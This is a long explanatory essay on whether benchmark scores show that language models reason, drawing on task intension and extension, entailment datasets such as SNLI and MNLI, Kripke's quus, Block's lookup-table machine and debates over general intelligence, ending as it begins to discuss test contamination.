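# Do benchmark scores show reasoning? What a task means, what a dataset measures, and what a model can do

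## How a task is described, sampled and scored

A language model is a computer program that takes text and estimates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It answers a question or writes a summary by drawing one piece after another from these probabilities. Researchers compare language models using shared benchmarks, each of which consists of a task, a dataset of examples and a scoring rule.

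Researchers often build a benchmark to measure a capability, such as deductive reasoning or reading comprehension. A capability is an ability that one can define without mentioning any particular task and that should show in several tasks. For example, someone who can reason deductively can do so in a logic puzzle and in a contract dispute.

Inferring that a model reasons because it correctly answers 90% of the items on a reasoning benchmark relies on several people's decisions. Someone put the task into words, someone wrote or gathered the examples, someone chose how to count right answers, and a reader took the score as a sign of an ability. Any of these decisions can go wrong, so the conclusion can be false even when the count is accurate.

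### Intension and extension

Philosophers of language distinguish what an expression means, its intension, from the things it applies to, its extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of "equilateral triangle", which means a triangle with equal sides, and "equiangular triangle", which means one with equal angles. The meanings differ, but the two expressions have the same extension because every triangle of one kind is also of the other. If one person sorted a heap of triangles by measuring only their sides and another by measuring only their angles, they would produce the same piles, and nobody could tell from the piles which method either had used.

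David Schlangen's *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) applies the terms "intension" and "extension" to research on language technology. The paper defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, where at least one side contains expressions of a natural language. A task has four parts: a set of inputs $S$, a set of outputs $A$, a function $\mathcal{L}: S \to A$, and a description $D_T$ to which the function must conform. The description is the task's intension. It is usually informal and relies on notions from outside the definition, such as "translation" or "is true of". The task's extension is a dataset of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$, assuming that each $y$ is the output $\mathcal{L}$ assigns to its $x$.

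The analogy with triangles is imperfect because the extension of "equilateral triangle" contains all equilateral triangles, whereas a dataset contains only some of the pairs that a task allows. Two different descriptions can therefore agree on every pair in a dataset and disagree on a pair outside it.

### Textual entailment from description to claim

Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual version, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither.

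That description alone isn't enough to collect data, because annotators need an instruction they can act on. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen 2020, in print 2021) gives a sample instruction: mark whether sentence B could normally also describe a situation that sentence A describes well. The word "normally" makes this task different from logical entailment, which allows no exceptions.

When Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, they had to decide whether the two sentences in a pair describe the same event. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts a report that a boat sank in the Atlantic if both are about the same sinking, and otherwise the two are neutral. Assuming that every pair describes one event produces absurd results, since a report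 of a judge's appointment would then contradict a remark about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues solved this by tying each pair to one photograph. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, saw a photo's caption without the photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field" the sample answers were, in that order, "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

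The instructions to these workers did not contain the word "entailment". They asked each worker to write a sentence that fit a given label, whereas a model is given two sentences and must predict the label.

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, of which Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 for testing. For roughly a tenth of the corpus, including all the test pairs, four more people chose a label. The "gold" label was the one that at least three of the five people picked. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. Bowman and colleagues left the 2% with no majority label out of the evaluation.

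The scoring rule is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which a system's label matches the gold label. Guessing yields about 33%. A pair on which the annotators disagreed counts as much as one on which they all agreed, and how a system reached its answer does not affect its score. The first good scores were 78.2%, for a simple classifier that used word overlap, sentence length and pairs of words, and 77.6%, for a neural network.

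People have drawn conclusions from such scores that go well beyond captions. Bowman and colleagues held that nearly all questions about meaning in language reduce to entailment and contradiction in context, and they called the task an ideal testing ground for theories of how to represent meaning. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, describe the task as a test of "reasoning rather than simple pattern matching". In a 2003 passage that Schlangen quotes, Cleo Condoravdi and colleagues made the weaker claim that recognising entailment is necessary but not sufficient for understanding language. Even that claim does not address how a system recognises entailment, and the 78.2% classifier got its score without any step that matched parts of the two sentences or turned the structure of one into that of the other.

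### Checking the dataset against the description

Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset from validating it. Verifying means checking whether its pairs are correct under the task description, while validating means checking whether they represent the task well.

The five votes per pair in SNLI were a form of verification. Part of MNLI, a 2018 dataset with the same three labels and premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English, has been verified much more thoroughly. Another team collected 100 human labels for each of about 1,500 MNLI pairs, and *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used these to rescore six language models. The majority label differed from the official one in 32% of cases. The 1,500 or so pairs are harder than MNLI as a whole, so this figure is not an estimate of the error rate in the full dataset. Replacing the official labels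 with the majority ones raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these pairs from 57.7% to 67.5%.

Many of these cases look more like gaps in the task description than carelessness. In one, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it". Of the 100 annotators, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. The instruction "say whether B follows from A" does not settle whether the opening "sorry" counts as an apology.

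In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) criticise Schlangen, who they say assumes that people generally understand a task in the same way. They asked 46 practitioners to rate how clearly and consistently the field defines eight language tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6. Entailment was among the lowest-rated tasks, with individual ratings ranging from 2 to 6. The sample is small and mostly academic. The criticism is also a little unfair, since Schlangen does warn that a task must be definite enough for competent speakers to agree on, and points to entailment as a case where annotators disagree without anyone being at fault. But Subramonian and colleagues are right to distinguish disputes about how well a dataset carries out a task description from disputes that arise because people have different descriptions in mind, and better annotation can resolve only the first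 kind.

Schlangen illustrates validation with a dataset of giraffe pictures, each paired with a sentence about it. The dataset passes verification because every sentence is accurate. It is still a poor example of the task "describe an image", though a good one of "describe an image of a giraffe". SNLI is open to the same objection, because all but a few thousand of its premises are captions from one collection of photographs. Adina Williams and colleagues therefore built MNLI from a wider range of sources.

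Validation has no standard procedure. It consists mostly of argument, supported by some experiments, such as withholding information that the task should require and checking whether the score drops. Schlangen suggests also collecting new data under the same description but with a different instruction, and testing the old model on it. Bowman and colleagues had already done something close to this. Their neural network, which scored 77.6% on SNLI, scored 46.7% on SICK, another entailment dataset with three labels. It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspect that subtle differences in how the two projects presented the labelling job caused the errors. If so, the network had learned one project's reading of the description, and "can recognise entailment" was too broad a conclusion to draw from its SNLI score.

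### From a task to a capability

If a dataset passes both checks and a model does well on it, we can draw a conclusion about the task. Concluding that the model has an ability such as reasoning takes a further argument, which benchmark papers mostly leave unstated and Schlangen spells out. To be good at task $T$, an agent must have a set of capabilities $C_T$. Competent speakers have a larger set $C_L$ that includes $C_T$. A model that masters $T$ therefore has some of the capabilities of a competent speaker. The argument for a reasoning benchmark has the same form, with reasoning as one of the capabilities in $C_T$.

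The weak point in the claim that a system must reason to do a task is that the evidence usually comes from people. We need to think about what a sentence implies before we can label a pair of sentences. Schlangen observes in a footnote that this may be true of humans only because they can't pick up the statistical regularities in a large dataset. A machine that can pick them up has a way to get the right answers that people don't have. The same questions could then be a fair test of an ability in people but a poor one in machines.

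The claim about $C_T$ must also be one that could be false. "Task $T$ involves the ability to do task $T$" is trivially true, as Schlangen points out, whereas "Task $T$ involves computing the syntactic structure of a sentence" could be false and is therefore worth testing. Claims about reasoning are often closer to trivial than they appear. If "inference ability" means only labelling sentence pairs as the annotators did, then a high score on entailment demonstrates it by definition. A more substantive claim would make predictions about sentences outside the dataset, for example that the model treats "No dogs are barking" as implying "No brown dogs are barking" and does the same with any other noun and adjective, including ones that were rare in its training data.

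In the 2019 paper, Schlangen asks two further questions about such claims. The first is whether the capability can be separated from the rest of a speaker's competence, so that a system built for it alone would not interfere with other abilities. The second is whether the task requires the whole capability or only part of it. If it requires only part, a model that does well on captions has shown only the inference that captions need, and any wider ability needs evidence from other tasks. Schlangen found little systematic work of that kind.

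Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) extended this framework beyond language in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine-learning researchers make and use datasets. In speech recognition, for instance, the intensional definition is that the output transcribes the audio, and the extensional one is the set of recordings with their transcripts. They also noted that the evidence a benchmark needs depends on why people care about the task. If people want transcripts, a benchmark is good when the task fits that use and the recordings resemble those the system will process. If the task is supposed to reveal a cognitive capability, whoever proposes it must show that success relies on abilities that can be defined outside the task and that carry over to other tasks.

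Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, used the distinction to criticise benchmarks for general abilities. They argue that in machine learning the dataset tends to define the task, and that researchers choose tasks for convenience. Their main language example is GLUE, a collection of tasks for "general language understanding" that includes MNLI. Its creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licences, file formats and room for improvement, without a theory of what understanding consists of. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called its DeBERTa model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's eight-task successor, "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues see a failure of construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure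 what people say it measures. Their argument shows only that the claim lacked support, since a haphazard set of tasks might still happen to track a general ability. They recommend building benchmarks for concrete, narrow tasks instead.

Reviewers of benchmarks now sometimes assess how a task is defined separately from what it measures. The codebook of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, has one question on how a benchmark defines its task and another on whether there is any initial reason to think the task could measure the phenomenon of interest.

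### From training sets to prompts

When Schlangen first wrote about benchmarks, a benchmark supplied both the test and the training material. Researchers would take a general language model such as Google's BERT, train it further on some of the benchmark's examples (fine-tuning), and score it on the rest. Schlangen compares this to a school that prepares its pupils specifically for the test. The model never received a description of the task. It received two sentences and learned to produce one of three label numbers. On Schlangen's account, the experiment measured how well a learning method could extract a capability from a dataset, but did not show whether an already working system had that capability. With fine-tuning, scores on MNLI rose from 86.7% for the larger version of BERT to 92.2% for Google's T5, according to the figures that Dikaios and colleagues collect.

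Today's general models usually get the task description itself, in a prompt. *LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) applies the old terms to prompts. A prompt can contain an intensional task description ("translate English to French"), some example pairs as an extensional one, and the new item to process. If the description and examples stay fixed and only the item varies, the prompted model computes a function, $\hat{f}$. Evaluation then measures how closely $\hat{f}$ approximates $f^*$, the function the prompt's writer had in mind.

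Prompting can now match fine-tuning on this task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave several models an instruction that ended "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction" and took the most probable of the three words as the answer. OLMo 3 32B, a model whose training data are public, reached 89.3% on MNLI with no example pairs in the prompt, compared with 87.8% for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI's training set.

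Testing a model with a prompt, without first training it on the benchmark's own examples, removes the worry that a high score merely reflects that special training. Test items may still have appeared in the web text the model learned from, however. Prompting also adds a source of error, because a model can fail by misinterpreting the request. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral models that had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. On four of five entailment benchmarks, these models did poorly with the prompt alone and much better when it included one worked example. A single example could hardly have taught them what entailment is. It more likely showed them what kind of answer to give, in which case the low scores without it understated their ability.

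A higher score need not mean more reasoning, either. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, only Grok 4.7 wrote out a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. It scored 71.8% on MNLI, while the small OLMo 3 7B scored 88.8%. On ANLI, whose annotators received a premise and wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, Grok scored 77.9% and OLMo 51.4%. The comparison is rough because Grok is only one model and answered only 400 items per task. Perhaps a model that thinks through a loosely worded pair disagrees with annotators who went by first impressions.

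### What else can produce a high score

A model that labels 90% of a set of entailment pairs correctly may have done so by inferring each hypothesis from its premise or by some other method.

A model may fit the examples without having learned the task. Bowman and colleagues found that their simple classifier, after training on only 100 pairs, treated "playing" in the premise combined with "outside" in the hypothesis as a strong sign of entailment. This works in a collection of photo captions, because most of the scenes are outdoors, but it would fail on a sentence about a chess club.

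A model may also do the described task in every case the description covers, but by a method other than the one the task's designers had in mind. A printed table of all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers gives the right answer to every question of the form "what is 47 times 86?" without multiplying anything. The table is as good as a calculator for someone who needs the product, but it shows that correct products can be given without an ability to calculate. Testing a language model on more items of the same kind cannot show whether its method on a given task resembles the table's or the calculator's.

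A model may also understand a task's description well but be unable to do the task. Some test items measure knowledge about reasoning, such as what a valid argument is or which named fallacy a passage commits. A model trained on many logic textbooks can answer these well and still mislabel a new argument. If a benchmark mixes these items with ones that require an inference, the total score does not show how many points came from each kind.

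A model may also use different methods on different items. It could reach 90% accuracy by drawing inferences on half of the pairs and relying on familiar word combinations for most of the others.

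## Why right answers fit many rules and many processes

Even if a model labels every pair in an entailment test correctly, the test contains only finitely many pairs, so the results do not determine which rule the model follows on other pairs of sentences. They also do not determine what process produces its answers, because two different procedures can give the same output for every possible input.

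### Plus, quus and grue

Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they say 125. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells this person that the right answer, going by their own past use of "+", is 5. On the sceptic's story, "+" has always stood for a function called quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* writes as

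$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and quus. Kripke attributes the problem to having had "only a finite number of examples" of the function, in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

Kripke's own question is about meaning. His sceptic asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition by "plus". The sceptic grants that the person remembers everything and calculates perfectly, and lets them cite any fact, including what went on in their head.

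Someone testing a model has an easier question, because they only need to know what the model will output, not what it means by "+", and they can find out about 68 + 57 by asking. But if the model outputs 125, a version of quus that departs from addition at 1,000 still fits everything seen so far, and some such rule will fit any finite set of answers. There are also many such rules. With three labels and just ten untested sentence pairs, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to label those pairs, all consistent with a perfect record on the rest.

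Most of these rules are silly, but some real machines follow rules like quus. A program that stores whole numbers in the usual signed 32-bit format adds correctly until a sum passes 2,147,483,647. On many systems, adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. Anyone who tried the program only on supermarket bills would conclude that it adds.

Nelson Goodman raised a related puzzle in 1955 with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds people have examined before the date are both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after it. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention a date to define "green".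 Which rule looks simplest therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts with. People who expect a model that is right about small sums to be right about large ones are assuming that it generalises as they would. It may, depending on its design and training, but its answers to small sums alone can't show that it does.

### What a run of right answers secures

Statistics does not choose between plus and quus, but it can limit how often a model is wrong. Let $p$ be the model's error rate on the whole population of items from which a tester draws at random. The probability that it gets $n$ independent items right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

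$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model answers 300 items correctly in a row, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a model that erred on 1% of items would get all 300 right only 4.9% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

This is quite a strong result when the tester draws questions from the right population. If both numbers in a sum come at random from 0 to 99, quus is wrong whenever either is 57 or more, which happens in about 68% of sums. The chance that it gets ten questions right is roughly one in 76,000. But if the tester only uses numbers from 0 to 56, quus is never wrong, however many questions the test has. A 300-item test has about a 3% chance of exposing a rule that is wrong on one item in 10,000.

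The 3/n bound assumes independent items, but benchmark items often come in related groups. The workers who wrote SNLI, the entailment corpus based on photo captions, produced three hypotheses for each caption, so a model that misreads one caption may get all three items wrong. In the worst case, 300 items from 100 captions provide no more evidence than 100 independent items, and the bound rises to 3%. The bound also assumes that nobody picked the model because it made no mistakes on these items. If researchers test 20 models that each err 1% of the time, they should expect about one to finish 300 items without a mistake.

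The most important condition is that future questions come from the same population as the test. Suppose that four-fifths of the questions people put to a model resemble the test and one-fifth do not. A model that answered all 300 test questions correctly could still have an overall error rate of almost 21%, because it could fail on every question unlike those in the test. The same arithmetic applies to calculators and language models, and a larger test of the familiar kind would still allow an error rate of 20%.

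### Interpolation and extrapolation

People who doubt that language models reason often say that the models mostly interpolate between remembered examples and become unreliable when they have to extrapolate. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) defines interpolation as prediction for inputs that the training data cover well, meaning inputs similar enough to training examples by some suitable measure. Extrapolation is prediction where the training data offer little or no support.

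A "suitable measure" is hard to find. Suppose we describe each input by a list of unrelated features and call a new input familiar if every feature falls within the middle 95% of its training values. With one feature, 95% of new inputs from the same source count as familiar. With 100 features, the share is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so nearly everything counts as extrapolation even though the source hasn't changed. A commenter who is evidently Buckner makes this point in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a thread on a philosophy blog, and adds that the distribution of a language model's training text is hard to describe because the text includes a good part of the internet. The commenter doubts that the distinction is still useful.

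Others in the thread are confident that the models only interpolate. One of them thinks most of what people do, including science, is also interpolation. If so, interpolating hardly distinguishes models from people. Another saw no reason to expect original proofs from such systems, but AI systems have since proved results that were open problems.

The distinction still works when an experimenter controls the training data and specifies how the test items are new. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers trained models only on text in which each verb stands next to its subject. The models then made verbs agree with their subjects even when many words separated them. This difference between the training and test sentences is clear without a general measure of similarity. The result is evidence that the models hadn't learned the rule "agree with the nearest noun", which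 would have fitted the training text just as well. It doesn't show how the same models would handle other kinds of novelty, such as a construction they had never seen.

### One function, several procedures

Even if a tester could check every possible input and rule out every relative of quus, the process would remain open. Mathematicians have two ways of thinking about a function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) sets side by side. In set theory a function is a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and its output, so two functions with the same pairs are one and the same. This is a function in extension. A function in intension is a rule for getting from the input to the output. "Add one" and "add two, then subtract one" have the same pairs but are different rules:

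$$\lambda x\,[x+1] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda x\,[(x+2)-1].$$

The notation $\lambda x[\dots]$ means "take $x$ and do what the brackets say".

A task's intension is its description in words, such as "Give the sum of these two numbers." This description determines the right outputs but not the procedure for producing them. A function in intension is more specific because it includes the procedure.

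The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar division in *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as one example. Marr's computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition suits shopping. The order in which goods are rung up should not change the bill, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows. Column addition, for example, works with Arabic numerals but not with Roman ones. The level of implementation covers the physical parts, such as metal wheels or transistors.

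A benchmark's task description and score belong to Marr's computational level, which covers what a system computes. The claim that a model reasons usually concerns the algorithmic level, which covers how the system computes it, at least on accounts that define reasoning by its process. On those accounts, the score is indirect evidence about whether the model reasons.

Errors and response times can still be evidence of the steps a system takes, even where its right answers aren't, because real procedures have limits. On a calculator with an eight-digit display, "add one" turns 99,999,998 into 99,999,999, but "add two, then subtract one" fails because it has to pass through 100,000,000, which doesn't fit. An accuracy score leaves out most of this evidence because it records only how many answers were wrong, not which ones or how.

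### Block's machine

The best-known argument that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason, and he argues against defining it by what a system says. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

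Block first strengthens this idea to avoid attacking a weak version of it. One problem is that judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, only about 200 lines long in one version, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words, and his secretary asked to be alone with it. So Block drops the judge and defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to a sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. "Capacity" allows for people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid. "Whatever they may be" means that success can't depend on which questions somebody happened to ask.

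Block then describes a machine that meets this definition. The number of sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team goes through them all and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the hour.

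The machine is built to have a sensible reply to everything, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the brilliant games that result are no evidence that Jones is a brilliant player. But if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block would credit the machine, rather than its makers, with what it then worked out.

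Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. The doctrine rules out at least one kind of process but doesn't require the human kind. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who wrote good films and journal articles just because their psychology worked quite differently from ours. In Block's view, the table machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying abstract principles. Block admits to being unable to say more, so the argument gives no test for which processes have this richness.

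*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it has no intelligence, without looking at its inner process. Failing a question about this morning's news would not show this, according to Block, because a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent. It is hard to see what else could give the machine away within the hour, since its makers have provided for everything an interrogator can type.

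### How large the table would have to be

Block considers the objection that the machine is impossible. Using a rough figure from the psychologist George Miller and an admittedly arbitrary guess, Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful English sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so there would be $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent machine could meet it even in principle.

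That reply succeeds against a definition, but it is much weaker against someone who treats conversation as evidence about a machine that actually exists. Shieber (2006) argues that the Turing Test can show that a machine meets the condition Block wants to add to it, if we ask for statistical proof instead of logical proof. Shieber thinks this difference has no practical importance. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) estimates how long a test a memorizing machine could pass under the laws of nature, based on the age of the universe.

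By Block's own numbers, the table quickly becomes too large to store. Even an economical version, with one reply for each possible series of remarks from the interrogator, needs $10^{90}$ entries by the sixth remark, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts differently and gets $10^{400}$ entries for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000.

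Addition shows the same thing with fewer assumptions. There are $10^{20}$ whole numbers of up to 20 digits, including zero, so there are $10^{40}$ ordered pairs to add. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold at most $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. Even at one bit per sum, it could store fewer than one in $10^{26}$ of the sums. A few right answers to sums drawn at random from this range are therefore enough to rule out that the model is looking them up in a stored table.

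Right answers to new questions don't rule out every process that falls short of reasoning. Column addition needs only a table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and an instruction to work from right to left. With enough paper, it handles sums of any length. A pocket calculator does something similar in its circuits, and few people would say that it reasons. Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program is an example in language. After a user types "My boyfriend made me come here", it can later output a question about whether something has to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". The program makes this reply by swapping "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", so the reply doesn't have to be stored, and the method works for countless sentences that its author never thought of. Block suggests that a machine with a modest number of stored conversations and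 some tricks of this kind might do as well in a Turing Test as most people, because people get bored and stop listening.

Choi tries to turn the contrast between storing and computing into a definition. A system's intelligence density is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}.$$

For a table, $C$ grows with every answer added, and the density falls towards zero. For an algorithm such as long multiplication, $C$ stays fixed while $N$ grows without limit, and Choi says that such a system "knows" its domain. An electronic circuit for adding $n$-digit binary numbers falls between the two. Doubling the length of the numbers roughly doubles the parts it needs, so its density stays constant, and by Choi's definition it computes sums without knowing addition. The definition captures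 something real about generality, but using it to guide testing raises the quus problem again, because no finite set of answers can show that a system would go on being right without limit. The definition also doesn't separate reasoning from calculation, since a short multiplication program counts as knowing multiplication.

The size argument also only works if nobody could have prepared for the questions, and people can prepare for a published benchmark. Block's machine can't exist for an hour of free conversation, but it can for a fixed test. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 items with three possible labels, so a file listing all the correct labels in order takes up around two kilobytes.

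Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some training text word for word but also produce text found nowhere in their training data, and that researchers have found limits to how much they can memorise. Language models are therefore not literally lookup tables, but a model may still have memorised the items on a particular test.

### The inference to the best explanation

We decide that other people can think without looking inside their heads. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, ask that we judge machines the same way. With other people, they write, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). On this view, no single test decides the matter, but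 evidence builds up.

This is an inference to the best explanation, in which we compare explanations for an observation and accept the one that accounts for it best. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is passing a Turing Test and holding an adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence. General intelligence is broader than reasoning, but the argument that a model can reason because it does well on a reasoning benchmark has the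 same structure.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments at Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could do any task with typed inputs and outputs, and would not be "in the least intelligent". His objection defeats Chen and colleagues' starting definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. It weakens their inference less, because that depends on which explanation is most likely, and a table larger than the universe is an unlikely one. Maudlin answers that size is irrelevant, and that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being so large. But this proof assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

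Maudlin has a better argument, about background knowledge. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that something is a fruit. If you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, when we infer how another person thinks from what they say, we rely on knowing that they have a human brain and aren't cheating with a phone, and we don't know anything comparable about a computer.

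The point is easy to put in terms of probability. Write $R$ for "the system reasons" and $S$ for "it gets a high score". Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\text{not } R \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}.$$

The first fraction on the right determines how much a high score should change our minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system that reasons gets a high score 90% of the time. If a person who didn't reason would get one 1% of the time, a high score multiplies the odds that the person reasons by 90. A model trained on most of the public web has other ways to reach the right answers. If it would get a high score 45% of the time without reasoning, the same score only doubles the odds. The same score can therefore be weaker evidence of reasoning in a machine than in a person, even if we accept Chen and colleagues' view that the same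 standard applies to both.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, that similar behaviour can come from different processes. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models gave confident verdicts. This is good evidence that the two arrived at their ratings differently. It is weaker evidence that the models don't reason, because Block's Martians also think differently from us. The difference also appeared in the models' behaviour when their confidence was examined along with their verdicts, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far in saying that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into the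 underlying process.

### What the training objective does and does not explain

Vannacci (2026) makes a stronger version of the appeal to background knowledge, arguing that we already have a full explanation of what language models do. *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes, when only people are. On Vannacci's view, we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain a language model's behaviour by the "statistical optimization of token prediction" (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes). To establish that a machine is intelligent, someone would have to show that its known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour. Vannacci's follow-up essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, adds that such a proof is possible in principle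 but that nobody has supplied it.

A machine's mechanism accounts for whatever it does, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that a mechanical explanation is insufficient. If such an explanation ruled out intelligence, a complete explanation of the brain would force us to stop calling people intelligent. A mechanical explanation needn't compete with one in terms of reasoning, since it may describe how the reasoning comes about.

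Vannacci's argument also moves from what training rewards to what the trained system does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Because developers first train language models to predict the next token, people infer that the models only predict tokens and so can't reason. Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in this inference. First, developers go on to train the models for other things, such as following instructions and giving answers that people prefer. Second, the objective that shaped a system doesn't completely describe what the system does. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but that doesn't explain how an eye forms an image. Similarly, "it predicts the next token" is true both of a model that completes "68 + 57 =" from memory and of one that adds the columns. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also calls it an error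 to take next-token prediction as proof that a system merely manipulates symbols without access to meaning.

Exposing the fallacy removes an argument against reasoning in language models, but it doesn't show that they reason. How developers make a model can still count against reasoning in a particular case, if it points to a specific alternative explanation. Millière and Buckner give the example of plausible chess moves, which are not very impressive if the model's training data contain thousands of recorded games. The contents of the data matter much more here than the training objective.

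Millière and Buckner therefore treat a score as evidence, which further facts can overturn. They use a distinction from cognitive science between performance, what a system does on some occasion, and competence, the underlying ability that performance is supposed to reveal. A system can succeed for the wrong reasons, or have the ability and still fail because of something unrelated, such as a confusing instruction. They recommend carefully controlled experiments with new materials, and studies of the internal mechanisms that cause a model's answers.

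Such experiments need a specific rival explanation to test. If the model has seen the answers, it should do worse on fresh questions of equal difficulty. If it relies on the wording of the hypothesis, its score should hold up when the tester deletes the premise. Saying that the model might be a giant table, or that it only predicts tokens, gives no prediction about its next score.

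## Remembered answers and scoring that departs from the description

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items, their answers or close copies of them. A model may retain nothing of an item it was trained on, so contamination raises a score only to the extent that the model retains this material.

Suppose that a model remembers a share $c$ of the items and gets those right with probability $m$, while it gets the others right with probability $a$. Its expected score is

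$$S = cm + (1-c)a.$$

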